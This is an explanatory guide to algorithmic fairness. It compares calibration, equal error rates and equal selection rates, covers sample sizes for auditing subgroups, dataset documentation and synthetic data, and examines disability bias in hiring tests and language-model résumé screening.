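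A person belongs to many groups. A score may be calibrated for women and for Black applicants but not for Black women over 50. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Hu concludes that only a perfect predictor could give a score the same meaning in every group a person belongs to. In practice, developers have to decide which groups matter. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen doubts that calibration is necessary for fairness, because people do not usually consider a lack of it in ordinary hiring to be unfair bias.

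The values b and c usually measure how much mistakes harm the employer or the hospital. In *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, Kasy (2024) objects that most definitions of fairness reflect the decision-maker's interests, such as profit, and proposes looking instead at how decisions change people's welfare. Long's view can take welfare into account. If a wrong rejection does more harm to members of one group, perhaps because they have fewer other offers, then b is higher for them and their cutoff should be lower. The case for a single cutoff therefore depends on mistakes doing about the same harm to everyone.

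### Equal errors

Supporters of equal error rates ask who pays for the system's mistakes. Chouldechova works this out for a court that gives a longer sentence to anyone rated high risk. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in sentence between groups is

(longer sentence − shorter sentence) × difference in false positive rates

If the sentences differ by 10 months and the false positive rates by 20 percentage points, people in one group serve an average of 2 extra months because of the system's mistakes, even if the system is calibrated.

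Hardt and colleagues also argue that requiring an employer to be equally accurate for every group gives it a reason to collect better data, because predicting badly for one group then hurts the employer itself. A single cutoff gives it no such reason as long as the scores are calibrated.

The main objection to equalizing error rates is that they depend partly on people far from the cutoff. In the two-group example, suppose 500 more people with no relevant training apply from group A and the system rejects them all. Group A now has 1,000 unqualified applicants instead of 500, and its false positive rate drops from 20% to 10%, although the system treats everyone as before. Corbett-Davies and Goel call this the problem of infra-marginality and conclude that differences in error rates are a poor sign of discrimination. Forcing the rates to match can mean rejecting promising people in one group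 or accepting unpromising people in another.

*What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* (Raghavan, 2024) describes a compromise proposed by Hellman. An auditor compares the ratio of false positives to false negatives in each group instead of requiring equal rates. If an organisation makes many more false positives for every false negative in one group, it may be weighing the two mistakes differently for that group. In the hiring example, there are 100 of each mistake in group A and 40 of each in group B, so the ratios are equal and there is no such sign. Base rates also affect the ratio, and Hellman treats a difference as a reason to investigate, not as proof.

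Developers should probably treat a large gap in error rates between groups as a reason to check whether their data are worse for one group, whether they have left out useful information, or whether the system is predicting the wrong thing. Equalising the rates without finding the cause could make decisions worse for everyone.

### Proportionate outcomes

Equal selection rates are easy to measure because they require no information about who was qualified. But an employer could achieve them by choosing carefully from group A and at random from group B. If it selected 350 people from each group in the example, at least 150 of those from group B would be unqualified, and at least 150 qualified people in group A would be rejected. Hardt and colleagues also object that the goal would rule out even a perfect predictor whenever base rates differ.

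The best reply is that differences in base rates can come from unequal opportunities or biased records. A group may have fewer qualified members because its schools were worse, or may only appear to because past managers rated its members harshly. Amazon's records contained few successful women engineers, but they didn't measure how many women could do the work. *Relative notions of fairness*, a textbook chapter by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, adds that race and gender can limit people's access to jobs, education, credit and housing at the same time. An employer that rejects people for lacking qualifications they had less chance to gain adds to their disadvantage, even if it judges those qualifications accurately.

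Some scholars would therefore openly correct for past exclusion. Raghavan describes a proposal by Davis and colleagues for a "reparative" hiring system that would give higher scores to women, trans and non-binary applicants for technology jobs. Even Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that different standards for different groups can be justified, for example where a diverse student body benefits all students.

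These replies support different remedies. If the records understate one group's ability, better measurement should raise its selection rate without a separate standard for that group. If schools left people less prepared, training or wider recruitment could change the base rate. Giving extra weight to group membership can act faster, but it raises the legal problem of treating people differently by group, and people disagree about how much past injustice one employer should repair.

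Data cannot settle that disagreement. Narayanan (2025) argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that it belongs in democratic politics. The paper also argues that researchers who present a strong correction as a technical fix will meet resistance, because redistribution remains broadly unpopular in the United States.

### What is owed to everyone

Narayanan objects more fundamentally that all these goals compare groups, so they can miss wrongs done to everybody. For example, a hiring tool that picks applicants by lottery has equal selection rates and error rates across groups, and it would pass many bias audits. But an employer that presents the result as an assessment of ability misleads every applicant.

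Some real products resemble this example. Narayanan knows of no vendor of machine-learning hiring tools that has allowed an independent audit of whether its product predicts job performance. Journalists who tested Retorio, a video-interview tool, found that digitally adding glasses to a candidate or a bookshelf behind them greatly raised the score. Even if such a tool makes errors equally often for men and women, it still judges applicants and may be scoring them on what is in the background. Narayanan would ask first whether the tool works, whether people can obtain an explanation and appeal, and whether the organisation should be making such predictions at all.

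But a minimum standard for everyone can't replace comparison. The medical-cost model that Obermeyer and colleagues studied predicted costs well, and they found its fault only by comparing the health of Black and White patients with the same score. When there are fewer places than people who need them, someone also has to choose among people who all have a good claim. Narayanan accepts group measures as diagnostics that can reveal a discriminatory system, but he objects to using them as targets and treating a system as fair once it meets them.

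### Why identical treatment is not enough for disability

Treating everyone identically can be inaccurate even where disability isn't involved. Among people with similar criminal records, women usually go on to commit fewer violent crimes than men, so a risk score that leaves out sex overestimates women's risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel report that this is why some jurisdictions, including Wisconsin, use separate tools for women.

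Tests often measure disabled people inaccurately. For example, a timed online game may be meant to measure how quickly applicants think, but an applicant with a hand tremor clicks slowly, so her score partly measures the tremor. Even if she gets the same game, time limit and cutoff as everyone else, the game doesn't measure the same thing for her. She needs an accommodation, such as extra time or a way to answer aloud.

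Matching group averages won't fix this, because disabled people face very different barriers from one another. An employer could select disabled and non-disabled people at the same rate by choosing only those disabled people whose disabilities don't affect their performance in the game. A person can also be at a disadvantage without the employer knowing why. Hedden gives poor eye contact in an interview as an example of a reason for unfair treatment that is unrelated to group membership. Hedden notes that this is an assumption, and it would be wrong for many autistic applicants.

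Calibrated scores can also be unfair to disabled people. If workers with tremors did badly because their employer never gave them suitable equipment, a low score will correctly predict their performance, but the system will keep rejecting people who could do the job with the right equipment. A fairness goal therefore has to count disabled applicants as qualified if they can do the job with reasonable accommodation.

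### Choosing for a job, a disease test and an offer of support

Developers should choose the goal before they see the results. Afterwards, a vendor can usually find a measure that makes the system look fair, even though almost every system fails some measure that a critic could use to make it look biased.

Applicants want to pass a job screen, so the mistake that harms them is a false negative, the rejection of someone who can do the job. A good main goal is equal opportunity, which means that people who can do the job have the same chance of selection in every group. Equal false positive rates matter less, since an unqualified person who gets an interview has not been wronged. Employers seldom learn whether the people they rejected were capable, so selection rates are the practical first check. Chouldechova considers equal selection rates well suited to employment and admissions. Without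 sound evidence that ability differs between groups, an employer has little basis for accepting a large gap in selection rates.

Equal selection rates are the wrong goal for a disease test, because they would require diagnosing the disease equally often in each group. Breast cancer is far more common in women, so diagnosing it equally often in men would mean missing sick women or treating healthy men. Calibration matters most here, because a doctor who orders a biopsy at a 10% risk needs 10% to mean the same for every patient. A calibrated test may be unable to meet the other goals. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a test for carriers of a disease that is more common in women. Unless the test is perfect, at least one of three things must happen: its estimates are skewed for at least one sex, women and men who don't carry the disease receive different average scores, or women and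 men who carry it do.

Calibration alone is not enough, however. Suppose 2% of patients with dark skin have a certain skin cancer, and a model that can't detect it in their images gives each of them a score of 2%. The model is perfectly calibrated for these patients, but with a cutoff of 10% it misses every case. A hospital should therefore also compare false negative rates between groups. If one group's rate is much higher, the hospital should look for better images or another test before it considers changing the cutoff.

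When a college uses a score to decide which students to offer support, the positive prediction is that a student will drop out, and a false positive usually means that a student gets help they didn't need. Unequal false positive rates are less troubling than in a court, as Raghavan notes of predictions used to help people. Overlooking a student who needs help is the worse mistake, so false negative rates should be similar across groups. Calibration also matters if staff work down a ranked list, because miscalibrated scores can rank students from one group above equally at-risk students from another.

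Ideally, the college would compare error rates among the students whom support would help, rather than among everyone at risk, though it would need a trial to identify those students. If the college also uses the score to steer students away from hard courses, a capable student could lose an opportunity because of a false positive, so the college should compare false positive rates as well.

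## Check who is in the training and evaluation data

To compare error rates between groups, developers need data on enough people from each group. They usually split their records in two, training the system on one part and measuring its mistakes on the other, the evaluation data. The system may work badly for a group that is scarce in the training data, and developers may not notice poor performance for a group that is scarce in the evaluation data. More training data won't fix the second problem. If a system has learned from 10,000 X-rays of Black women but the evaluation data contain only 20, developers still can't reliably measure its error rate for them.

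### Too few people to detect an error

Suppose a system detects a disease in 80% of the patients who have it. The positive prediction is that a patient has the disease, so a false negative is a missed case. If an auditor tests the system on n patients with the disease, the detection rate they measure will usually (about 95 times in 100) fall within this margin of the true rate p:

margin = 1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n]

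With 50 patients, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.16/50), or about 11 percentage points, so the auditor could easily measure anything from 69% to 91%. With 1,000 patients, the margin falls to about 2.5 points.

| Patients with the disease | Margin of error | Patients to test if 10% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11 points | 500 |
| 100 | 8 points | 1,000 |
| 400 | 4 points | 4,000 |
| 1,000 | 2.5 points | 10,000 |

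Only patients who have the disease count towards n, the sample size for the detection rate. A vendor that tested its product on 500 women may have calculated that rate from 50 of them.

When an auditor compares two groups, the margin of error for the gap is the square root of the sum of the two groups' squared margins. For 50 women and 1,000 men it is still about 11 points, so adding more men hardly helps. The usual formula for a single group's margin is unreliable when the rate is near 0% or 100%. If a system detects all 10 cases in a small group, that formula gives a margin of zero, but by a better method, the Wilson interval, the true rate could be as low as 72%.

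Vendors of medical AI seldom publish the figures needed for these calculations. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 545 studies of 252 radiology products. Of these studies, 392 described the patients by sex, age group or race, but only 77 also gave the product's performance for those groups. Those 77 studies covered 52 products, leaving 200 without such results. Only eight studies reported both the patients' race or ethnicity and the product's performance for those groups. Neither newer studies nor those funded by the manufacturer were more likely to report subgroup performance. The search ended in November 2024, and manufacturers may hold unpublished results. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* (2026) found no product approved in Japan with reported performance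 by age, sex or ethnicity.

An overall figure guarantees very little about a small group. If a group makes up a share x of the patients with the disease, the lowest detection rate it could have is

lowest group rate = 1 − (1 − overall rate)/x

Walston and colleagues calculate how low a product's detection rate for one group could be, given its overall rate. A widely studied chest X-ray product detected 84% of cases on average. Women made up 47% of the patients, so the rate for women could be as low as 66% if every missed case was in a woman and women also made up 47% of the sick patients. The overall rate guarantees less for smaller groups. In the typical dataset, 9.8% of patients were Black, so a product with an overall rate of 95% could be detecting only 49% of cases in Black patients.

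They also calculate how many patients a fair comparison needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gap between the sexes, such as 95% against 85%, a tuberculosis study needs about 140 infected patients of each sex. If 10% of the people tested have tuberculosis, the study must test about 1,400 women and 1,400 men. One of the published studies had only 1,232 patients in total, and 14 of the 21 tuberculosis datasets were probably too small. Detecting a 5-point gap would take about four times as many patients.

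### Too few examples to learn from

*Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for detecting sudden kidney injury that worked less well for women because its training data contained too few of them. The number of examples needed depends on the task.

*Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on short written answers from California's eighth-grade science test. About 15% of the students were English learners, and human markers had given each answer 0, 1 or 2 points. For each of 21 questions, the researchers trained four versions of BERT, a small, old language model, on equal numbers of answers. One version was trained only on answers from English learners, one only on answers from other students, one on the natural mix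 and one on an even split of the two groups. The researchers checked whether each version changed the gap between the two groups' average scores.

For questions with about 30,000 or 1,000 answers from English learners, they found no significant change. For those with about 200, the training mix mattered:

| Who scored the answers | Median accuracy | Median score gap between the groups |
|---|---|---|
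| Human markers | | 0.49 |
| Model trained on the natural mix | 76% | 0.47 |
| Model trained on other students only | 74% | 0.43 |
| Model trained on half of each | 76% | 0.37 |
| Model trained on English learners only | 54% | 0.14 |

The last two gaps are significantly smaller than the human one. A smaller gap is not necessarily an improvement, because a model that gives nearly everyone the same score will also produce one. The model trained only on English learners got almost half of the scores wrong. The half-and-half model was as accurate as the model trained on the natural mix but still narrowed the gap, so balancing a small dataset is not automatically safe.

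The reassuring result for 1,000 answers is weak evidence because it rests on five questions, and the statistical test treats each question as one observation. Even if a model had widened the gap on all five, the p-value would have been 0.0625, above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the test could not have found a significant change. The result for 30,000 answers is more convincing because the median gap under every model was within 0.02 points of the gap in human scores. Guo and colleagues measured accuracy across all students together, so their figures don't show how often the models mis-scored English learners.

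### When a well-represented group still does worse

An AI system can work badly for a group even when its training data include many of that group's members. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied CheXzero in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*. CheXzero is a foundation model, meaning a general-purpose model trained on a large body of data. It learned to read chest X-rays from images and doctors' reports at a Boston hospital, where about 48% of the images were of women.

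The researchers compared CheXzero with three radiologists on 666 X-rays from Stanford. It was at least as accurate as the radiologists for the three conditions the researchers highlight. But it missed disease more often in women than in men, and more often in Black patients than in White patients, and these gaps were larger than the radiologists'. The gap between Black women and White men was especially large. On the Boston images, CheXzero was also more likely to wrongly classify women, Black patients and people aged 18 to 40 as healthy.

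These gaps are estimated less precisely than the paper suggests. It reports p-values as small as 10⁻²⁰⁶ for the comparison with radiologists, but 666 X-rays and three readers can't support values that small. The researchers probably applied the test to 1,000 resamples of the same images, which adds no new patients. In the Spanish data, the largest gap between women and men was 24 points, for multiple nodules, with a published interval of 22.5 to 26.0. Only 102 X-rays showed that condition, so the true margin of error is probably more than 10 points either way. The better evidence for the gaps is that similar ones appeared in several countries and for many conditions. In the Spanish data, 31 of 48 findings had a gap between the sexes of more than 5 points.

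Yang and colleagues suspect that CheXzero uses signs of a patient's sex, age or race as shortcuts. They predicted all three from its internal features more accurately than radiologists could from the images, but this does not prove that the shortcuts cause the missed diagnoses. Compared with a conventional model trained on labelled diagnoses, CheXzero had smaller gaps on the Boston test images but generally larger ones elsewhere, so a hospital can't assume that a result from another site will hold for its own patients.

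Newer general-purpose models can still be less accurate for some demographic groups than for others. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 286 radiology cases, each presented with eight combinations of race and sex. There were ten significant differences in accuracy between groups when the models had a basic instruction, but none when the researchers told them to reason step by step. A hospital should therefore evaluate a model with the same instruction its staff will use.

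### Why more data does not cure a bad target

More data reduces random error, but it does nothing about a target that is wrong in the same direction for a whole group. The average score that a model learns for a group is roughly

true average + recording error for that group + random error

and only the random error shrinks as the dataset grows. Suppose markers give English learners 0.2 points less than other students for equally good science. A model trained on 200 answers may learn that penalty only roughly, while one trained on 30,000 will reproduce it faithfully. The medical-cost software had this problem, so its bias showed up again in a much larger set of patients.

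Guo and colleagues cite a study of automated writing assessment in which the software added no bias of its own against English learners but copied the bias in human scores. Their own experiment could not detect such copying because they treated the human scores as correct. The same problem can occur with X-rays. Developers often use software to extract diagnoses from old radiology reports, so if a radiologist missed a woman's pneumonia, she is labeled healthy in the data, and a model that also misses it is marked correct.

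The remedy for unreliable records is to measure a sample more accurately, even a small one. A school could have experts re-mark a few hundred answers without knowing who wrote them, and a hospital could check X-ray diagnoses against later scans or biopsies. The hospital's sample should include people whom both the system and the records label as healthy, because both may have missed disease in some of them.

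### Overlapping subgroups

Separate results for women and for Black patients can hide a problem among Black women, but checking every overlap soon leaves too few people in each subgroup. Two sexes, five age bands and four racial groups make 40 subgroups, and adding disability status makes 80. If 1,000 patients in the evaluation data have the disease the system is meant to detect, the 40 subgroups have 25 of them each on average, and many will have far fewer. With 25 patients, a measured detection rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. An auditor who makes 40 independent comparisons at the usual 5% significance level should also expect about two false alarms, even if the system treats everyone equally.

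Auditors should therefore choose the most important overlaps between groups before seeing the results, based on who is already known to get worse care or fewer jobs. They can collect extra cases from those subgroups or pool cases from several sites. Over-representing a small group is safer in evaluation than in training, because the auditor calculates each group's rate separately and can weight the groups back to their real proportions for the overall figure.

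A subgroup that is still too small for a reliable estimate should be listed separately in the results, with its count and margin of error. Merging it into "other" hides the lack of evidence. For a very small subgroup, having experts examine each case may be more useful than calculating a rate.

### What dataset documentation should cover

These checks require a record of who is in the data and how they got there. Carey, in *Radiologists offer roadmap for measuring and addressing AI bias*, describes a study of 23 public chest X-ray datasets that found race or ethnicity reported only 17% of the time. The roadmap recommends recording age, sex, race and ethnicity, within privacy rules, along with the hospital, the scanner, the angle of the image and whether the patient was staying in hospital. The technical details help explain why a model does worse for one group. For example, if most of a dataset's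 Black patients came from one hospital with an older scanner, a model may do worse for them because of the scanner.

The most detailed guidance for health data is STANDING Together, a set of 29 recommendations that Alderman and colleagues developed with more than 350 people from 58 countries. Eighteen cover what the people who compile a dataset should document, and the rest cover how developers use it. The documentation should list the groups in the dataset and any known to be missing, with the reasons. For example, people with impaired mobility may be absent from a clinical trial because they couldn't easily get to the eligibility appointment, and if the dataset has no field for disability, later users won't know they are missing.

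The documentation should also explain how the compilers obtained information about each personal trait. Patients' own descriptions are preferable to a receptionist's guess or a computer's estimate. The documentation should give the share of people recorded as "unknown", "other" or "prefer not to say", and show whether test results or follow-up visits are missing more often for some groups. If 30% of patients have no recorded ethnicity, a comparison between ethnic groups covers only the other 70%, who may differ from those left out. Compilers should say if they merged categories, filled in missing values or added synthetic records.

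The recommendations improve the information available about a dataset, but they don't set a minimum number of people from each group or show that a system trained on the data is fair. *Data Fit for Health Equity* (Laws and Cockburn, 2025) reports that regulators in the UK and Australia have acknowledged them, but they remain best-practice guidance. Few tools exist for applying them, and applying them in full may be expensive. Alderman and colleagues intend them to prompt questions, not to serve as a checklist. A vendor could follow every recommendation and still have data unsuitable for a particular hospital.

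### Synthetic data

When real examples are scarce, developers can generate artificial ones. In *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025) built a model that produces chest X-rays from a written description of the findings and the patient's age, sex and race. They generated about 565,000 images, trained a diagnostic model on them, and then trained that model further on about 67,000 real X-rays.

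This model was more accurate at all five test sites than one trained only on real images. The researchers also measured how often each model wrongly declared sick patients healthy. The gap in this rate between the best-served and worst-served overlapping subgroups shrank by 19.3% on average but remained large. In the Boston data, it fell from 26 to 21 percentage points for subgroups by sex and race, and from 61 to 52 for subgroups by sex and age. In the Spanish data, the gap in overall accuracy grew slightly, though the change was within the margin of error.

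The generator produced the fewest usable images for the racial group with the least real data. It was trained on only 2,452 images of Asian patients and produced about 98,000 usable images of them, compared with about 156,000 for each of the other three racial groups. The researchers checked each image by using other models to predict the patient's race, sex and age, and discarded images that didn't match the description. This may favour images with features that those models associate with a group, and so leave out some of the group's real variety.

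A newer study, *Diffusion-synthesized Chest X-rays improve fairness and diagnostic performance* (Rehman, Chen and colleagues, 2026), reports larger gains. It measures accuracy as the chance that a model scores a sick patient above a healthy one. Raising the synthetic share of the training data from zero to 100% reduced the accuracy gap between racial groups from 0.062 to 0.010, and the gap between the sexes from 0.030 to 0.003. Overall accuracy rose from 0.911 to 0.932.

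It is unclear how much of this came from better representation. Only about 10% of the synthetic images had demographic labels, and the researchers also gave every disease the same number of images, which could have improved the model by itself. The two studies also disagree about training only on synthetic images. Rehman and colleagues found that models trained this way generally beat models trained on real images, whereas Moroianu and colleagues found that they did slightly worse on new images from the hospital that supplied the training data.

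Badola, Zhang and Li (2026), in *On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-generated Texts*, gave GPT-4 and GPT-4o real student essays and asked them to infer each writer's race or ethnicity and write new essays as if from that group. The models often guessed wrong, and the mix of groups they inferred did not closely match the real one. Adding the synthetic essays to the training data could reduce bias in an automated scoring system even when the guess was wrong. The benefit may therefore come from more varied examples, not from accurate imitation of how a group writes.

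Synthetic data can be worth trying in training if developers test the resulting system on data from real people. It can't replace real data in evaluation, because a generator trained without examples of how a disease looks in some group can't produce data that shows whether a system would miss it. Synthetic data also can't correct a bad prediction target, since the generator learns from the same records.

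### A data check for buyers

A hospital can carry out the following check before it buys a system for detecting disease, and an employer or school can adapt it.

1. List the people the system will judge, using last year's records. Choose the groups and overlaps to compare before seeing any results from the vendor.

2. Ask the vendor for the same breakdown of its training data and, separately, its evaluation data. It should include the sites, dates, equipment, share of unknown values and any synthetic records. Treat a group that is missing from the evaluation data as untested, whatever the overall accuracy.

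3. Ask for counts as well as percentages. Suppose the system detected 41 of 50 cases in women and 450 of 500 in men. The rates are 82% and 90%, but the margin for the 8-point gap is about 11 points. The system could be 19 points worse for women or 3 points better, so the vendor can't claim that it works equally well for both.

4. If the vendor gives only an overall rate, use the formula for the lowest group rate. For a group with 20% of the cases, an overall rate of 90% guarantees only 50%.

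5. Find out who decided which patients had the disease, and how. Have specialists recheck a sample from each group without seeing the system's answer.

6. Run the system on the hospital's own past cases without letting it affect care. About 140 confirmed cases per group are enough to have a good chance of noticing a 10-point gap when the detection rate is around 90%. A smaller hospital can pool its results with others. An employer usually has to begin with selection rates instead.

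7. If a group remains untested, write into the contract how the vendor will collect the missing evidence and by when. Until then, doctors should keep reading that group's scans as they did before, and should not take a negative result from the system as a reason to skip one.

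## Include disabled people in design, data and testing

Comparing a system's results by disability is rarely as simple as comparing them by sex, which nearly every hospital record includes and which divides patients into two large groups. According to *Navigating a new era in cardiovascular disease epidemiology* (Emeto, 2026), about 1.3 billion people, or 16% of the world's population, have a significant disability. Their impairments vary widely. An online test may work well for a wheelchair user and a deaf applicant but be impossible for a blind applicant. If an employer counts all three as disabled, good results for the first two can hide the failure for the third.

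Dividing disabled people by impairment soon leaves groups too small for reliable measurement. In a group of 20, a selection rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points.

Most employers won't have even that much data, because many people don't disclose a disability. Some participants in a survey by the American Foundation for the Blind (AFB) never told the employer about theirs during hiring. Missing disclosures can make an unfair test look fair. Suppose an employer selects 450 of 900 non-disabled applicants (50%) and 30 of 100 disabled applicants (30%), an impact ratio of 0.6. Only 40 of the disabled applicants disclose. They get extra time, and 18 of them are selected. The other 60 take the test unchanged, and 12 are selected. In the employer's records, the selection rate is 45% for disabled applicants and 48% for everyone else, a ratio of 0.94.

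Fair treatment may also require a different procedure, such as extra time for an applicant whose hand tremor slows her in a timed game. OpenGlobalRights' *When algorithms decide who belongs* explains that disability law in most countries requires employers to provide reasonable accommodation of this kind. Developers therefore have to test for barriers in the procedure as well as for prejudice. A paired test that adds a disability to a résumé can show prejudice, but it can't show that a blind applicant was unable to open the online assessment.

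### How language models treat a stated disability

Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, tested 29 language models on invented candidates for 177 occupations, which cover nearly half of US employment. They wrote 100 résumés for each occupation and made eight versions of each résumé, one for every combination of male or female, Black or White, and disabled or not. Each model made 70,800 choices between two different candidates' résumés.

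The two candidates differed in qualifications as well as group, so the researchers used a regression to separate the effects:

log(chance of picking candidate 1 / chance of picking candidate 2) = β × difference in group + δ × difference in qualifications + λ × difference in order on the page

Twenty of the models were instruction-tuned, meaning their developers had trained them further to follow instructions and human norms. These models selected disabled candidates 6% less often than otherwise identical candidates without a disability (β = −0.066, so the ratio of their chances is e^β = 0.94). When choosing between the two, they picked the disabled candidate about 48 times in 100. They selected women 13% more often than men, about the same advantage as an extra year of education, and Black candidates 8% more often than White candidates.

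Every instruction-tuned model favoured women, but the direction of bias on disability varied between models, with some favouring disabled candidates. An employer can't assume that the average across models applies to the one it uses.

Wang and colleagues compared these results with a review of 169 experiments in which researchers sent invented applications to real employers.

| | Instruction-tuned models | Human employers |
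|---|---|---|
| Women compared with men | 13% more | 4% more |
| Black compared with White candidates | 9% more | 32% fewer |
| Disabled compared with non-disabled candidates | 6% fewer | 41% fewer |

The figure for Black candidates is 9% here, not 8%, because the comparison averages the models differently. On these numbers, a disabled applicant would do much better with a language model than with a typical recruiter. The comparison is rough, though, because the human experiments counted replies to applications, whereas the models had to choose one of two people. The penalty from human recruiters also varies between studies. In one US experiment that Wang and colleagues cite, disclosing a disability reduced employers' interest by 26%.

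The researchers also compared ten instruction-tuned models with their versions from before this training, which they call alignment. Alignment increased the advantage for women by 396% and for Black candidates by 413%, and it increased the penalty for disabled candidates by 152%. These percentages are large partly because the original effects were small. The 152% increase implies that the disability penalty in these pairs grew from about 3% to about 8%.

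Before alignment, the models had also given almost no weight to qualifications. Alignment increased the weight of each qualification by 235% to 352%, more than it increased the disability penalty. The penalty therefore shrank relative to the weight of a year of education, even though a disabled candidate's chance of selection fell. Alignment also made the models mark down candidates from all three groups more heavily when their résumés showed no work experience, and disabled candidates most of all, which could hurt disabled people looking for a first job.

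Wang and colleagues suggest that disability fared worst because it appears less often in alignment data. They examined 110,295 examples meant to teach safe behaviour to Olmo-3, the only model family in the study with fully open training data. Disability came up in 4.6% of them, compared with 5.8% for gender and 5.1% for race. Examples about how people perceive or treat the group were 22% fewer for disability than for gender and 33% fewer than for race. Examples arguing for the group's equality were 34% fewer than for gender and 40% fewer than for race. This is a plausible cause, but the evidence comes from one part of one family's data, and nobody has retrained a model with more examples about disability to see whether the penalty disappears.

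Declining to say whether they have a disability may not protect applicants from discrimination. In *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025) asked five smaller models to choose between three candidates with the same name, sex, race and qualifications. One candidate stated a disability, one stated that they had none, and one preferred not to answer. All five models chose the candidate without a disability most often. One model's explanation was that this candidate had built a career "without needing accommodations" and might be more adaptable. Such explanations may not show why a model made its choice, but a recruiter who reads them could absorb the stereotype.

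Many employers ask about disability on a diversity monitoring form. They can prevent the answers from biasing the model that screens applicants by keeping them out of its input, but a résumé may still reveal a disability. In *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024), Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues asked GPT-4 to compare a real computer science student's résumé with a longer version that added a leadership award, a scholarship, a panel talk and a society membership, all related to disability. GPT-4 should have ranked the longer version first every time, but did so in only 15 of 60 trials.

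| Disability mentioned | First place with GPT-4, out of 10 | First place after instructions about disability, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Unspecified | 5 | 10 |
| Blindness | 5 | 8 |
| Depression | 2 | 2 |
| Cerebral palsy | 2 | 5 |
| Deafness | 1 | 9 |
| Autism | 0 | 3 |

The second column shows results from a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had told to avoid prejudice and apply principles of disability justice. It did better overall, but its results for depression did not change. An auditor who tested only an unspecified disability would have concluded that the problem was solved. Ten trials with one résumé and one job are too few to rank the impairments reliably, and GPT-4 is now an old model. Still, the differences are large enough that auditors should test several disabilities separately. The candidates in Wang and colleagues' study reported only "a disability", so the 6% penalty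 could also vary by disability.

The same risk arises when a teacher tells a language model that a student has a learning disability and asks it for feedback on the student's work.

### Tests that applicants cannot complete

Two studies presented in 2026 at CHI, a conference on how people use computers, examined the hiring procedure itself. For *Disqualified by Disability*, Luria, Scherer and colleagues (2026) asked 17 disabled Americans to take up to eight hiring tests on two commercial practice sites. Eleven were hourly workers and six were lawyers or law students. *Screened Out* (Luria, Scherer and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report on the same participants, found that nine of the 17 could not complete at least one test because of their disability, and seven more scored below the fifth percentile on at least one.

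| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Mental arithmetic game | 7 of 17 could not complete it, and 9 scored below the fifth percentile |
| Judging emotions from photographs | 2 of 17 could not complete it, and the rest averaged 31 out of 100 |
| Choosing what to do in 18 workplace scenarios | Of 7 people with cognitive disabilities, 1 could not complete it and 4 scored in the bottom quarter |
| AI-scored video interview | 14 of 17 completed it, and the software classified only one of them as ever looking happy |

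The reasons varied. The arithmetic game showed sums on moving objects that participants had to click. For most blind and low-vision participants, the tests did not work with their screen readers, which read a page aloud. One blind participant got through another game by running text recognition on the screen and simulating mouse clicks, which takes considerable skill. A deaf participant would have understood the instructions better in American Sign Language. A participant with a facial injury could not smile or frown for the interview software. One site offered 25% more time, and the other offered no accommodations.

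The study had no non-disabled participants for comparison, and its practice tests may differ from those employers use, so it can't show how many disabled applicants fail real tests. But one blind participant is enough to show that a screen reader can't read a game, and that problem would be no less serious in a larger study.

Kameswaran, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Surveilling Suitability*, studied job interviews in which applicants record video answers for software to score. They spoke to 19 disabled people in the US, 11 in focus groups and eight individually. Participants expected to lose points for their tone of voice or lack of eye contact, and some described rehearsing gestures and speech to hide their disability in interviews. A participant with dyslexia found it hard to organise an answer within the time limit. Others missed being able to ask an interviewer to clarify a question,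 or to find out whether the building had a lift and how the employer treated disabled staff.

Only nine of the 19 participants had taken an AI interview. None of the nine had succeeded with one, but the study can't show whether the software was the reason. The others were reacting to a marketing video from the vendor HireVue and the researchers' account of how the scoring works, so their answers are better evidence of why people might avoid these interviews than of how the software scores people. HireVue announced in 2021 that it had stopped analysing faces.

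A larger survey suggests that most disabled applicants can get through automated tests, but that they have trouble more often than non-disabled applicants. Shock and Silverman (2026), in *Working with the Machine*, surveyed 362 recent job seekers, 251 of them disabled. Disabled and non-disabled people were equally likely to have faced an automated test or interview. Among those who described one, 10% of disabled people ran out of time, compared with 5% of non-disabled people, and 15% had some other trouble, compared with 5%. Only three non-disabled people reported each problem. The difference in running out of time could easily be due to chance, and the difference in other trouble is only just statistically significant.

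Individual accounts describe two disabled applicants who needed help with hiring tasks that had nothing to do with the job. A blind applicant closed her screen reader because a test warned against having other programs open, then hired a friend to click the buttons. Another employer wanted a video showing 270 degrees of an applicant's face before the interview. He couldn't hold a phone or turn his head to the right, so he needed a caregiver's help.

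More encouragingly, Glazko and colleagues describe a study of a hiring assessment, with data on 400,000 people, that compared candidates who used accommodations for colour blindness, dyslexia or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) with those who used none. It found that the vendor's methods for preventing unequal results had worked. However, it could count only people who had asked for one of these three accommodations, so it would miss anyone who did not disclose a disability, needed a different accommodation or dropped out.

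### Speech recognition

An AI interview usually turns speech into text before it scores the answer. If the software mishears an applicant, a good answer can get a poor score. Luria and colleagues cite research showing that speech recognition performs worse for speakers with a variety of disabilities. Developers measure such mistakes with the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words spoken

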